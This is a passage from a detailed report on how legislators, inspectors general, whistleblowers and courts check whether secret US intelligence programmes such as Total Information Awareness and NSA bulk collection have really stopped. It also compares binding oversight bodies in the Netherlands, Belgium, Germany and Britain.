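The substitutes were incomplete, since neither would normally capture an email that stayed on American networks and involved no foreign target. The NSA had also chosen to end the programme, so it was not evading an order. Still, a citizen who heard in 2013 that the collection had ended would probably have assumed that the government had lost access to this kind of information, when it had lost access to only some of it.

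In June 2015 Congress banned bulk collection under the provision the court had used to approve the email programme, and under similar powers. The ban did not cover collection overseas. An overseer could therefore confirm that there were no bulk orders under the banned provision without learning how many Americans' records the NSA was obtaining elsewhere.

### Banning an office or a capability

The choice of what to name in a stop order affects how easily an overseer can check compliance and how the work might continue.

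| What the order names | How to check it | How the work can continue |
|---|---|---|
| An office | See whether its staff, budget and contracts have gone | Another office takes over the projects |
| A programme and its successors | Trace its contracts, software and data | Officials use an exception, or deny that the new project is a successor |
| A practice, such as tests without consent | Inspect what staff actually do | Staff do it in secret, or do related work that the order allows |
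| A legal authority | Review the orders and data obtained under it | The agency gets similar data under another law |
| A capability | Look for it in every agency | Officials argue that their system falls outside the definition |

A ban on an office is easy both to obey and to avoid, because obeying it requires no change to the research itself. The Pentagon could close Poindexter's office in a few weeks, and any reporter could confirm that it had closed.

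A capability ban would, for instance, forbid all agencies from searching private records for patterns that might identify future terrorists. In 2003 Lara Flint of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked for standards on the technology itself, a less drastic measure than a ban. She told Fox News that closing the Total Information Awareness (TIA) programme would not stop other agencies from doing similar research.

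But such technology is hard to separate from ordinary computing. According to Williams, a GAO survey found 199 federal data-mining projects in operation or development in 2004, even though it left out most classified ones. A ban on data mining might also prohibit software that looks for false benefit claims. A narrower ban would need exceptions, and agencies would then describe their systems to fit those exceptions.

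Congress ran into this difficulty in 2007, when it required agencies to report their data-mining activities each year. It defined data mining as a search for patterns that suggest terrorism or crime, and excluded searches that begin with a particular person. In the first report, in 2008, the director of national intelligence therefore omitted link analysis, which typically starts from a known suspect and maps that person's contacts. TIA had supplied link analysis, among other techniques, to the investigators at Guantanamo.

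A ban on a programme and its successors avoids some of these problems, but someone must decide what counts as a successor. Shared contractors are weak evidence that one programme succeeded another, because a specialised field has few experts. In September 2002, a year before the ban, ARDA awarded $64 million for its own data-mining research programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. At least six of the contractors also worked on TIA. Former officials described ARDA's programme as a spin-off of Poindexter's work, but it already had its own budget and contracts, and Congress did not act against it. Basketball was clearly a successor, because it had the same lead contractor, system and written description as the TIA prototype.

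Section 8131 already covered successors and components throughout the government, so a broader ban would not have stopped Basketball. The exception mattered more, and it described a type of tool without naming any projects. Congress could instead have listed TIA's contracts, software and data on the day of the ban, and required agencies to notify the responsible committees before taking over any item. If the projects had to stay secret, the list could have gone in the annex. The negotiators who wrote the exception probably knew what it would save, but a list would have given Wyden something to check in 2006 without asking Hayden.

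## Audits, inspectors general and insiders

In 2006 Senator Wyden had to ask officials whether other agencies had taken over Total Information Awareness, because he could not look inside those agencies himself. Inspectors general often have that access. They audit and investigate an agency from within, and report both to its head and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) puts the number of statutory inspectors general at 70. They need accurate records and employees willing to talk to them, and a determined agency can interfere with both.

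### Comparing one record with another

An audit examines a whole programme, while an investigation examines one person's conduct. The Congressional Research Service adds that audits must meet stricter evidence requirements than inspections, which usually cover one facility or one aspect of a programme. A check on a stop order would normally begin as an audit or inspection and become an investigation if somebody seemed to have disobeyed it.

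The auditor first needs access to the compartment, but the people she is auditing may control its access list. She also needs to know which neighbouring compartments exist, since the work may have moved into one of them. She then establishes when the order took effect and exactly what it covered. Most of the remaining work is comparing what the programme did with what the order required.

| Record | Who keeps it | Possible sign that work continued | Innocent explanation |
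|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Finance office | New commitments after the stop date | Bills for earlier work or closing costs |
| Contracts | Contracting officer and company | A new order to the same company in similar words | The company has other work for the agency |
| Staff | Personnel and security offices | The old team charges its time to a new account | Specialists have joined a lawful project |
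| Stores | Custodian and manufacturer | Less material than the production and disposal records imply | Poor record-keeping |
| Logs | Guards and computer administrators | People still enter the laboratory or run the software | Staff are dismantling and archiving |

One suspicious record proves little without others to compare it with. Suppose a laboratory that had to stop work in March is still paying 30 engineers in June. If it has terminated its contracts and the engineers' timesheets show them packing equipment, it is probably closing down. If they are ordering components, it probably isn't. Comparing records is useful because different people keep them for different reasons. A guard who logs who enters a building, for example, usually isn't thinking about how an auditor will interpret the log.

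Auditors rarely have time to read everything. Suppose 10 of an office's 500 payments went to a forbidden project. A random sample of 50 payments has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of those 10, and a sample of 100 about a 90 per cent chance. The auditor must still recognise the payment when she sees it, so she would do better to start with the old programme's contractors and staff than to sample at random.

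### Two sets of reports on Cambodia

The comparison fails when all the records contain the same false information. From March 1969 to May 1970, American B-52 bombers secretly attacked North Vietnamese bases in officially neutral Cambodia. They flew more than 3,600 sorties and dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs. No stop order was in force against the raids, but the system that hid them could have hidden a breach of one just as well.

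For each raid, commanders in Saigon requested a strike on a target in South Vietnam, and the routine paperwork was based on that request. Most of the aircrew received an ordinary briefing. The pilots and navigators received separate instructions to follow any directions from radar controllers on the ground, who told bombers where to fly and when to release their bombs. A courier brought the real coordinates to the radar site shortly before the raid.

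Major Hal Knight supervised controllers at one of these sites, at Bien Hoa near Saigon. His team worked out the new bombing run and guided the aircraft across the border. Afterwards Knight burned the papers that showed the real target and reported a strike on the South Vietnamese one. Accurate reports went to a small group of officials through a separate channel.

An auditor who checked the records of fuel, bombs, flying hours and maintenance would have found that they agreed, because the aircraft had flown and dropped their bombs. Only the recorded location was false, and the ordinary records of it all derived from the same false request. To discover the deception, the auditor would have needed evidence that did not come from that request, such as photographs of the South Vietnamese targets, which would have shown no new craters, or a conversation with a navigator.

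Knight was troubled because falsifying an official report is an offence under military law. He said that when he asked a superior whom the reports were meant to deceive, the superior guessed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. After leaving the Air Force, Knight wrote to Senator William Proxmire, and on 16 July 1973 he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon acknowledged the raids the same day. Earlier that year it had given the committee classified figures showing no B-52 strikes in Cambodia before May 1970, so the false records had misled people with the right clearances as well as the public.

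Under this system, an auditor would have received the false reports unless somebody told her to ask for the accurate ones. Defenders said that the system deceived nobody who was entitled to the truth, since accurate reports existed and the administration had told a few senior members of Congress. That may explain the motives of the officers who designed it. The *New York Times* had reported raids on Cambodia as early as May 1969, but Congress did not establish the facts until it had a witness who could describe the paperwork.

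### Who can stop an inspector general

Three inspectors general matter most for secret programmes. The Pentagon's inspector general works under the Inspector General Act of 1978. Congress created the CIA's present office by a separate law in 1989, and in 2010 it created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that the director of national intelligence coordinates. The president nominates all three and the Senate confirms them. Four intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, including the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, have their own inspectors general.

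All three offices have a right to the records of the bodies they oversee and can question staff. They can also subpoena documents from outside the government, and the Pentagon's inspector general can compel testimony from people who are not federal employees. That power could help in checking a stopped programme, because a contractor's former engineer may know where the work went and would not risk an agency job by testifying.

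The same laws let the head of the agency block an inquiry.

| Inspector general | Who can block an inquiry | On what ground | What Congress must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Secretary of Defense | To preserve national security, where the inquiry needs access to operational plans, intelligence or similarly sensitive matters | The inspector general reports the block within 30 days, and the Secretary gives reasons within another 30 |
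| CIA | CIA director | To protect vital national security interests | The director gives reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days |
| Intelligence community | Director of national intelligence | To protect vital national security interests | The director gives reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days |

Other departments have similar provisions. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) responded to a former inspector general's warning to Congress about the Treasury's version. Publicly known uses are rare. In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used her authority to postpone publication of a report on alleged links between the CIA, the Contras and cocaine dealers, which came out about six months later.

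A formal block is an unattractive way to hide a programme, since the required notice alerts the committees that there is something to hide. An agency can get a similar result by arguing about clearances or producing records slowly, which triggers no such notice. In March 2026 Congress learned of obstruction by the Department of Homeland Security because the department's inspector general chose to report it. *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes his complaint that the department's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications".

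An inspector general's authority is also limited by organisational boundaries. The Pentagon's inspector general can trace a project from the Air Force to the Navy but has no right to inspect the CIA. The intelligence community's inspector general has a wider remit, but it covers only activities within the director of national intelligence's responsibility. Neither they nor the CIA's own inspector general can order a programme to stop. They make recommendations, as John Earman did in his 1963 report on MKULTRA, and the head of the agency decides what to do about them.

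### The auditors whom intelligence agencies keep out

GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its auditors for an unwelcome report. It can also follow money from one department to another, which in theory makes it the natural choice for auditing a programme that may have changed agencies.

Intelligence agencies have resisted audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for decades. A 1949 law lets the CIA director account for confidential spending with a signed certificate instead of the usual receipts. GAO audited parts of the CIA's work in the 1950s but gave up in 1962 because the agency gave it too little access. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that Congress had given intelligence oversight to the intelligence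 committees and that GAO therefore had no role in it. GAO rejected that reading.

Congress tried to settle the dispute in 2010. The White House threatened to veto a bill confirming GAO's access, so the compromise instead required the director of national intelligence to write rules on access. His 2011 directive says agencies should generally cooperate with GAO but usually withhold information it wants for reviews of "core" intelligence work, including collection operations and funding. An auditor would need that information to establish whether a secret collection programme had ended.

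The executive branch argues that the intelligence committees already have cleared staff, and that every extra auditor is another person who could reveal a source. But the committees' staffs are small, and comparing several years of contracts and payments takes a lot of work. GAO also audits classified Pentagon weapons programmes, so its staff can handle secrets. A committee could ask for a few named GAO auditors to work on one programme under its own security rules, which would give perhaps five more people access.

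### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The 17 included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. Their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, computers and networks. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general.

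The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before removing an inspector general, but Trump gave neither. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that he had almost undoubtedly violated the law, but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general in the case. She reasoned that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable harm, and that Trump could lawfully remove them again after giving notice. She postponed deciding on any other remedy until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies.

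The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", as quoted in *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026) by the conservative outlet PJ Media. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, had already argued in Storch's case that this principle applies to inspectors general, because officials a president cannot remove are not accountable to voters.

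After *Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to defend a law that let a president remove an inspector general only for misconduct. A duty to give notice and reasons is a lighter restriction and might survive, since the president can still remove any inspector general after a month's notice. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so the legality of the dismissals was still unsettled that summer.

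Thirty days' notice before an inspector general is removed may matter little to her career, but it gives Congress time to ask what she was working on and to secure her files. Without it, an inspector general who had just discovered that a cancelled programme was still running could lose access to the evidence overnight, before she had told anyone outside the agency.

Inspectors general's offices have become smaller and less active since the dismissals. An undated Lawfare count lists 19 dismissals and 39 vacant posts. By July 2026 the average cabinet department's office had over 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) found that cabinet departments' offices issued 15 per cent fewer audits on average and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half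 of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024.

Those averages cover the Pentagon but not the CIA, and they do not separate secret programmes from other programmes. The effect on secret work could be larger, because a new auditor needs clearances and time to learn the programmes. The old system had faults too. *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the council that polices inspectors general missed deadlines and discarded complaints it should have investigated.

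### How an intelligence employee complains to Congress

When records are false or no audit takes place, overseers depend on insiders like Knight. Since 1998 the law has given employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. This includes a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity involving classified information, a false statement to Congress, or the deliberate withholding of important facts from it, but not disagreements about policy.

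1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, either her own agency's or the intelligence community's.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, he sends it to the head of the agency or, if he serves the whole intelligence community, to the director of national intelligence.
3. That official has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, with any comments.
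4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may approach the committees herself. She must first give notice through the inspector general, then obtain and follow instructions on how to do it securely.

A programme that continued despite a ban on its funding should easily fit the definition. A programme that a president publicly ended and then secretly resumed might not fit, because a president can usually reverse his own order. The complaint would then have to rest on a breach of another law or on the failure to tell Congress.

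The procedure can stall if the inspector general does not believe the complaint, the head of the agency denies that it is an urgent concern, or the security instructions do not come. The 1998 law set no deadline for the instructions, and it does not let a court review the decisions of the inspector general or the agency head.

### Two complaints that arrived late

On 12 August 2019 a CIA employee complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire should have forwarded it by 2 September. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, which advised that the deadline did not apply because the president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity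 under Maguire's authority.

The wording of the law partly supported the Justice Department's argument, because it limits urgent concerns to intelligence activities. But the argument meant that lawyers who worked for the subject of the complaint made the decision instead of the inspector general. Dozens of inspectors general protested that this would deter future complaints. Atkinson told the intelligence committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, without describing it, and they received it on 25 September after two weeks of public pressure. Without his letter, they might not have known what to demand. Trump removed Atkinson the following April, saying he no longer had the fullest confidence in him.

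A second, much longer dispute began on 21 May 2025, when an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. The complaint alleged that somebody had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*). Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

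Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided in June that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee then chose to approach the committees directly, which required security instructions from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month. Christopher Fox, who took over in October, learned that "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay. In December Gabbard told him that she had not known about the problem and would provide the instructions as soon as practicable.

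She gave final approval on 30 January 2026. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on 2 February, 257 days after the employee filed it and the same day the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the dispute. Members of the Gang of Eight and some of their staff could read it but not keep it. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* also attributes the delay to a government shutdown and turnover in Gabbard's office. The shutdown started in October, so it cannot explain the first four months.

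AP's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reports that Gabbard's office denied any delay in getting the complaint to the committees and said the complaint's classified details had made the review "substantially more difficult". Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated the matter as an urgent concern. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House intelligence committee, said he agreed with both inspectors general that the complaint was not credible, though Johnson had reached no view on the second allegation. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was still concerned about the complaint's contents and the delay.

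The public record shows that Gabbard was the subject of the complaint and ran the office that had to clear it to go to Congress. That office faced no consequences for taking eight months. The record does not show that she deliberately blocked the complaint. Congress could fairly easily fix both the delay and the conflict of interest by setting a deadline and by giving the job to another official when the director is the subject.

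### Protection on paper

The ordinary whistleblower law for federal employees excludes the intelligence agencies. In 2012 President Obama issued a directive that forbade these agencies to retaliate against staff for using approved channels, either by dismissing them or by withdrawing their security clearances. Congress put similar protection into law in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to an inspector general and then ask for a review by a panel of three other inspectors general. They generally cannot sue under these rules, and the panel can only recommend a remedy.

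An intelligence agency's own procedures may give a dismissed officer some protection. On 2 July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must let 19 officers appeal against their dismissal and, in some cases, seek reassignment. The officers had worked on diversity programmes and were not whistleblowers. The dissenting judge, quoted in Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office* (2026), argued that Congress had given intelligence directors "unfettered discretion" to fire staff. If the Supreme Court adopts that view, an officer dismissed after making a complaint will have even fewer ways to contest the dismissal.

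Evidence on how well the protection against retaliation works is scarce and not encouraging. In February 2018 the *Daily Beast* reported on an unpublished review by staff of the intelligence community inspector general. They had examined 190 allegations of retaliation at six agencies and found only one that the agency had decided in the employee's favour, after 742 days. Some of the other complaints were surely unfounded, though nobody can tell how many without the files. Even so, an employee deciding whether to speak up would see a 1 in 190 chance of winning a retaliation complaint.

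The case of Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, probably influenced his colleagues more than any statistic. He helped Pentagon auditors who were examining a costly NSA surveillance project, and later gave information to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents. His lawyers said he had gathered some of the papers for the auditors. The case collapsed in 2011 and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The government could say it had prosecuted him for mishandling secrets and not for helping the audit, but that distinction might not reassure other employees.

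### Are the internal channels enough?

Officials who think internal oversight can curb a classified programme without exposing sources or methods in the press can point to the CIA's interrogation programme. In 2003, employees told the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, that they were worried about the treatment of detainees. He could read the cables and interview the interrogators, and he finished a critical report in May 2004. The CIA's director suspended the harshest techniques the next month, almost five years before a president banned them.

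But the suspension was short, and the administration approved some of the techniques for a new prisoner within weeks. In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered a review of Helgerson's office after complaints that it had treated officers unfairly. Internal channels had brought the facts to people who could stop the programme, but they wanted it to continue.

The security case against going further is strong for some complaints. Fox called the report at issue in the Gabbard dispute the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. According to press accounts, it came from an intercepted conversation between two foreigners, who might change how they communicated if they learned that the NSA was listening. When the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief legislators himself, the general counsel of Gabbard's office warned in a letter that Bakaj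 or his client might break the law "inadvertently or otherwise" (AP, *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026). An employee may also be wrong, and a disclosure could then expose a real source in support of a mistaken allegation.

That is a good argument against telling the press but a much weaker one against telling a cleared committee, whose members and staff already handle such material. Internal channels work best when the misconduct occurs below the agency's head, who can then end it. They are least reliable when the head or the president wants a forbidden programme to continue, because those officials also control the access lists, the security instructions and the inspector general's job. Knight took his account to a senator after he had left the Air Force. A serving officer who wanted to give a senator the same account of an intelligence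 programme today would have to ask her agency how to do so.

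## Courts and independent bodies that can order a stop

An inspector general who finds that a forbidden programme is still running can only recommend that the agency end it. Some countries also have courts, commissioners or tribunals whose decisions the agency must obey. But these bodies usually know less than an inspector general, because they have few staff and get most of their facts from the agency they are judging.

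### Advice and binding decisions

An advisory body examines an activity, reports its findings and leaves the decision to a minister or the head of the agency. Officials often follow the advice because ignoring it may lead to a scandal or a difficult hearing, but they can legally reject it. If a body with binding powers refuses permission or orders a halt, continuing the activity is itself unlawful.

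If an agency needs a judge's prior approval, the activity cannot begin until the judge acts. Approvals also expire, so the agency must reapply to continue. By contrast, a contract stop-work order lapses if nobody acts on it. A body that can only halt activities already under way must first find out about them. After an activity has taken place, a tribunal may be able to quash the authorisation or order the agency to destroy what it collected.

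Officials may treat an approval as binding for years without anyone testing whether it is, as happened with the American surveillance programme that Senator Rockefeller objected to in 2003.

### The signature that President Bush replaced

President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme in October 2001 and renewed it every 30 to 60 days. The programme intercepted some international calls and emails and collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk. James Comey, the deputy attorney general in 2004, later testified that the programme "required signature by the attorney general certifying to its legality", according to In These Times' *For the Record a Portion of the Transcript of James Comey's Testimony*.

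That signature was a White House practice, not a statutory requirement. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) described what happened when the Justice Department withheld it. In December 2003 Jack Goldsmith, who ran the department's office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the White House he was not sure the programme could continue in its current form. He recalled officials there saying several times that they would halt it if the department found no legal support for it. But they controlled who could know about the programme, and he spent weeks persuading them to let Comey be told about it.

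In early March 2004, Comey and Goldsmith concluded that the department's earlier opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was collecting and could not support all of it. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, agreed with them on 4 March. He fell ill and went into hospital the same day, leaving Comey in charge. On 9 March Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asked for a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused to recommend one.

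The next day the White House briefed the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders' consensus was that the programme should continue, though several Democrats who attended later disputed this. That evening he and the president's chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft stated his objections and told them that Comey was now the attorney general. Comey testified that he had seen "an effort to take advantage of a very sick man", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*.

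Bush renewed the programme on 11 March, with Gonzales certifying it in place of the attorney general. Bush also tried to authorise parts of it retroactively, according to the History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*. Goldsmith then advised Comey that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, including the Justice Department. The department's refusal was therefore only advice, which the president could override in a day.

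Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, all considered resigning. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that Comey and Mueller threatened to. In the inspectors general's more exact account, Mueller drafted a letter on 12 March withdrawing the FBI from the programme, and he told Bush he might resign if ordered to continue without the department's agreement. He never sent the letter, because Bush told him to settle the legal problems with Comey. Bush also told Comey he would shut the programme down if Congress had not changed the law by 6 May.

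On 16 March Gonzales rejected Comey's written advice, saying that the president had already settled what the law meant, but three days later Bush changed the programme. The government blacked out much of the description of that change when it released the inspectors general's report. emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013) quotes a leaked draft by the NSA's inspector general that describes it. Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave the NSA a week to stop and block access to the records it already had. The agency did so on 26 March.

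The threat of resignations probably persuaded Bush more than the legal argument did, since his counsel had dismissed that argument only days before. If FBI director Mueller and much of the Justice Department's leadership had resigned in an election year, the White House would have found it hard to explain why without revealing the programme. Mueller could also withdraw agents who followed up the NSA's leads. A junior lawyer with the same objections would have had much less influence.

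The order stopped only the internet collection, while the rest of the programme continued. Officials immediately began looking for another legal basis for the collection. EFF, a digital rights group, describes this as the point when the NSA moved from presidential authority to court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection in July 2004, less than four months after it had stopped.

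By January 2007 the government had moved the NSA's whole surveillance programme under court orders, so a judge could refuse permission. Later that year Judge Roger Vinson rejected a fast procedure for adding foreign telephone numbers and internet addresses, because he read the law as requiring the court itself to find probable cause. He approved a slower version in May, and the NSA could then cover only a fraction of the foreign targets it wanted. Vinson's decision was binding until August, when Congress passed a law that removed the need for such orders.

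### The alert list

In May 2006 the surveillance court also began overseeing the collection of Americans' telephone metadata. Telephone companies sent the NSA call records every day, nearly all of them involving people who were not suspected of anything. In return, the agency agreed to search the records only for numbers that met a standard of "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning that specific facts would lead a prudent person to suspect a link to a terrorist organisation.

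The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), written by Judge Reggie Walton, describes how the NSA had broken this rule since the first days of the programme. The agency kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counter-terrorism staff. Each day its computers checked incoming call records against the list and reported any matches. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11 per cent) had met the court's standard.

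The NSA's procedure allowed further analysis of the call records only for approved numbers. Analysts therefore did not map the contacts of all 15,900 unapproved numbers, and the intrusion was smaller than the figures suggest. But the court had restricted access to the records, and comparing an unapproved number with them was a form of access.

Some NSA staff had thought the restriction applied only to "archived" data, and incoming records did not count as archived until the agency stored them in a particular database. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where and when to store the data, so it could have avoided the restriction by delaying the archiving.

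The NSA had also told the court that every number on the list complied. In August 2006 an agency lawyer drafted the first report and asked colleagues to check that it was accurate. Nobody corrected his description of the list, and the government repeated it in similar form in every later report until December 2008. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood the technical system. The regular reports, which the court had asked for as a safeguard, misled it for more than two years.

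The executive branch discovered the problem itself. According to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009), Justice Department lawyers discussed the list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009 and questioned it the same day. The government notified the court six days later. On 28 January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) ordered the government to name every official who had known that the list contained unapproved numbers and to give the date each had found out. In the same order, it raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral for investigation. No public record shows that the court held anyone in contempt.

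Walton acknowledged that he had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". The surveillance court has judges and a small legal staff, but no inspectors who can examine the NSA's computers. Telephone customers could not complain because they did not know the agency had their records. The public learned of the breach only in September 2013, when the government released the papers (Los Angeles Times, *NSA admits wrongly adding 16,000 phone numbers to ‘alert list’*, 2013).

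### Six months of restricted access

The NSA shut down the alert process on 24 January 2009, and the government argued that no further remedy was needed after its technical fixes. Walton disagreed, partly because earlier fixes had failed. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the call records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which data they were searching. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to choose to open the records. Two analysts still searched for 280 more unapproved numbers between December and January. In February the agency found that a second automated tool had been breaking the rule since 2006.

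On 2 March Walton allowed the NSA to keep collecting the records but barred it from using them for normal intelligence work. A small technical team could check the data and test the safeguards. Anyone else needed the court's permission for each search for a number. If there was an imminent threat to life, the NSA could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

Walton considered it imprudent to stop the collection, even though that would have protected privacy more completely, because the government had sworn that the programme was vital to national security. He still ordered the FBI director to explain the programme's value under oath. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports about 2,549 telephone numbers, but the government gave only three examples of new investigations, all of them preliminary.

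He also required the NSA to finish a full review of its systems, report every breach it found, show that its fixes had passed tests and propose new rules for access. At the end of April the NSA told the Justice Department about more breaches, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009) of 9 July still required the court's permission for searches. The U.S. government's *Report of the US* (2009), submitted on 19 August, confirmed that the alert process remained off.

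In early September the court again let the NSA decide for itself which numbers met the standard, six months after Walton had taken that power away. Later that month the government reported that analysts had been sharing search results with colleagues who lacked the required training. Walton held a hearing and on 30 October issued an order allowing analysts to share results with NSA staff who had the right training and permissions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

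Walton's restrictions worked better than an order to "comply in future" would have. The NSA could not use data it wanted in the normal way until it had explained its systems to the court, so it had a strong reason to finish the review. But the court learned of the continuing breaches from the government and could not independently confirm that only the permitted staff were searching the records.

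### Binding powers in Europe

Several European countries have given specialised bodies the power to make binding decisions, partly because surveillance interferes with the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts have repeatedly held that this interference needs independent control.

In the Netherlands, a minister's permission to use the most intrusive intelligence powers takes effect only if a board called the TIB finds it lawful. The TIB has existed since 2018 and has three members, most of them with long experience as judges. A separate committee, the CTIVD, examines how the agencies use their powers. Under the 2017 intelligence law, its general reports were advisory, but its complaints department could issue binding decisions.

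In July 2024, a temporary Dutch law changed the oversight of investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. The government argued that foreign hackers changed servers faster than the intelligence agencies could obtain new approvals. In some cases the agencies may now follow a target to another server without new approval from the TIB. In return, the CTIVD monitors the operation as it happens and can order the agencies to stop the operation and destroy data. Ministers can appeal these orders to the country's highest administrative court.

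Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan because he thought it weakened the checks made before an operation begins. The change gives overseers evidence of what the agencies do, which an application cannot provide. But the CTIVD has to notice a problem during a fast-moving operation, whereas the TIB could prevent an operation that needed its approval from starting.

In Belgium, a commission of three magistrates must approve the most intrusive methods, such as hacking a computer, and can suspend those it finds illegal. The Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee, known as Committee R, then makes the final decision. It can also take up a case on its own initiative or after a complaint. Committee R can end the method, forbid the agency to use the data and order their destruction, which makes its order more complete than one that only stops collection. The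 agency cannot appeal.

Germany's Independent Control Council began work in January 2022, after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that constitutional rights also protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance. Six senior judges on the council check important surveillance orders before the foreign intelligence service, the BND, carries them out. If they find an order unlawful, it lapses. Their power covers only the BND's technical surveillance of foreigners abroad, and another commission handles the interception of people in Germany.

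Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister's decision to issue an intrusive surveillance warrant has normally needed approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints afterwards and can quash warrants, award compensation and order agencies to destroy records.

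| Body | When it acts | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Before collection and at each renewal | Refuse an order or restrict the use of data | Learns of breaches mainly from the government |
| Dutch TIB | Before the minister's permission takes effect | Block the use of a power | Sees a plan, not the operation |
| Dutch CTIVD | During and after an operation | Under the temporary law, end the operation and order data destroyed | Outside that law, binds mainly through complaints |
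| Belgian Committee R | After a special method has begun | End the method, bar use of the data and order their destruction | Binds only on special intelligence methods |
| German control council | Before surveillance, and in later checks | Make a surveillance order lapse | Covers only the BND's technical surveillance abroad |
| UK judicial commissioners | Before a warrant takes effect and at renewal | Refuse approval | Depend on a truthful application |
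| UK tribunal | After a complaint | Quash warrants and order data destroyed | Can decline to use these powers |

### MI5 and the warrants that the tribunal left in place

The most important recent case before Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal concerned MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. The law required MI5 to delete intercepted and other personal data once it no longer had grounds to keep them. In *Liberty, Privacy International* (2023), named after the two campaign groups that brought the case, the tribunal found serious failures to comply from late 2014. MI5 did not know exactly what one of its main computer environments contained, and an internal paper compared much of it to the "wild west".

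MI5 told the commissioner about the problem in February 2019 and accepted that it should have done so in 2016. The tribunal's account of the preceding months helps explain the delay. On 4 October 2018 an internal paper rated some legal risks red, the highest level. Two weeks later MI5 told the Home Office that the risk had fallen to amber and that it therefore no longer needed to brief the commissioner. At the end of October a board paper warned that he might refuse further warrants until MI5 fixed the problem.

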